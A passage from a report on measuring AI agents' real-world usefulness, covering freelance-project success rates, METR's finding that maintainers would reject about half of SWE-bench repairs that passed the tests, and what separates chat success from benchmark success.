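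The setup probably caused some of the early failures. Sessions for agents that operated a computer had a default limit of one hour, and producing a piece of work cost $2.34 on average. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects using text commands and 0.8% using a mouse and screen.

The human times may also be too short for this comparison. They come from specialists who did the work with tools they used every day. METR instead timed outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small experiment. If an outsider needed 14 times as long as the freelancer, the gap for Sonnet 4.5 and Astra would disappear. Timing competent non-specialists on a few dozen of the projects would show how much of the gap is due to the specialists' speed.

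The index leaves much freelance work untested because it excludes projects that need a team or contact with the client, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can take over whole professions.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

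METR's tasks and the freelance projects differ in their judges, type of work and setup, so comparing them can't show how much depends on the judges. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) kept the agents' work the same and changed only how it was scored. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written repairs for 95 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Of these repairs, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

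The maintainers decided whether they would merge each repair into the program, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower under review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. These two gaps imply that, of all the repairs, about 58% passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. On METR's curve, a drop from 58% to 33% is equivalent to making the tasks 3.3 times as long, although the repairs and the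 bugs were the same.

The maintainers rejected some repairs because they didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs of their own, and others because they broke another part of the program. The mildest complaint was about code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. METR found GPT-5 considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where a repair passed the tests without really working.

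Style alone can't explain the gap. Even when METR counted every repair that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, agents scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

The study doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no reviewer's comments to respond to, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems with quality and conventions. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers not to penalise missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would have raised the 68%.

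Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found a valid repair for only one report. This suggests that overly lenient tests were the larger problem on these three programs. OpenAI's earlier audit found many more faulty tasks, but it looked only at tasks that models often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up.

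The scoring rule is therefore a feature of the task, like its length or the clarity of its instructions, and it determines which other features matter. To pass the tests, an agent has to find the fault and correct the program's behaviour, but to satisfy a maintainer it also has to know the project's coding conventions. An easily fixed bug in a part of the program with strict conventions could be easy when scored by tests and hard when scored by a maintainer. Difficulty estimates fitted to test results would not reflect this difference.

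It is less clear whether stricter scoring changes the pace of progress. Scores under review rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with an even larger margin of error.

### Separating the model from its user

In autumn 2025, Claude succeeded in 67% of chats by its own grading, on work that would take a human 3.1 hours on average. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2.1% of freelance projects when working alone, and those projects had a median length of 11.5 hours. If success fell with task length at the rate METR usually finds, the difference in length would lower a 67% success rate to about 39%. The remaining 37 points could come from chat users' choice of tasks, their corrections along the way, the more lenient grading of chats or the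 different kinds of work.

For several of these influences, this report has only field evidence. Benchmarks leave out the user, so they can't show that experienced users succeed more often at the same kind of task, and most benchmarks contain no animation or architecture. But in records of ordinary use, these influences change together. For example, software requests in chat differ from everyday ones in their length, who makes them and how visible a failure is.

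Small changes to the existing studies would separate some of the factors that affect success. A company could have employees delegate a random sample of their tasks, including ones they would normally do themselves, and compare the success rate with that of tasks the employees chose to delegate. Researchers could repeat the freelance projects with a client who answers questions and comments on a first draft, and have the same judges apply the same standard to the final version.
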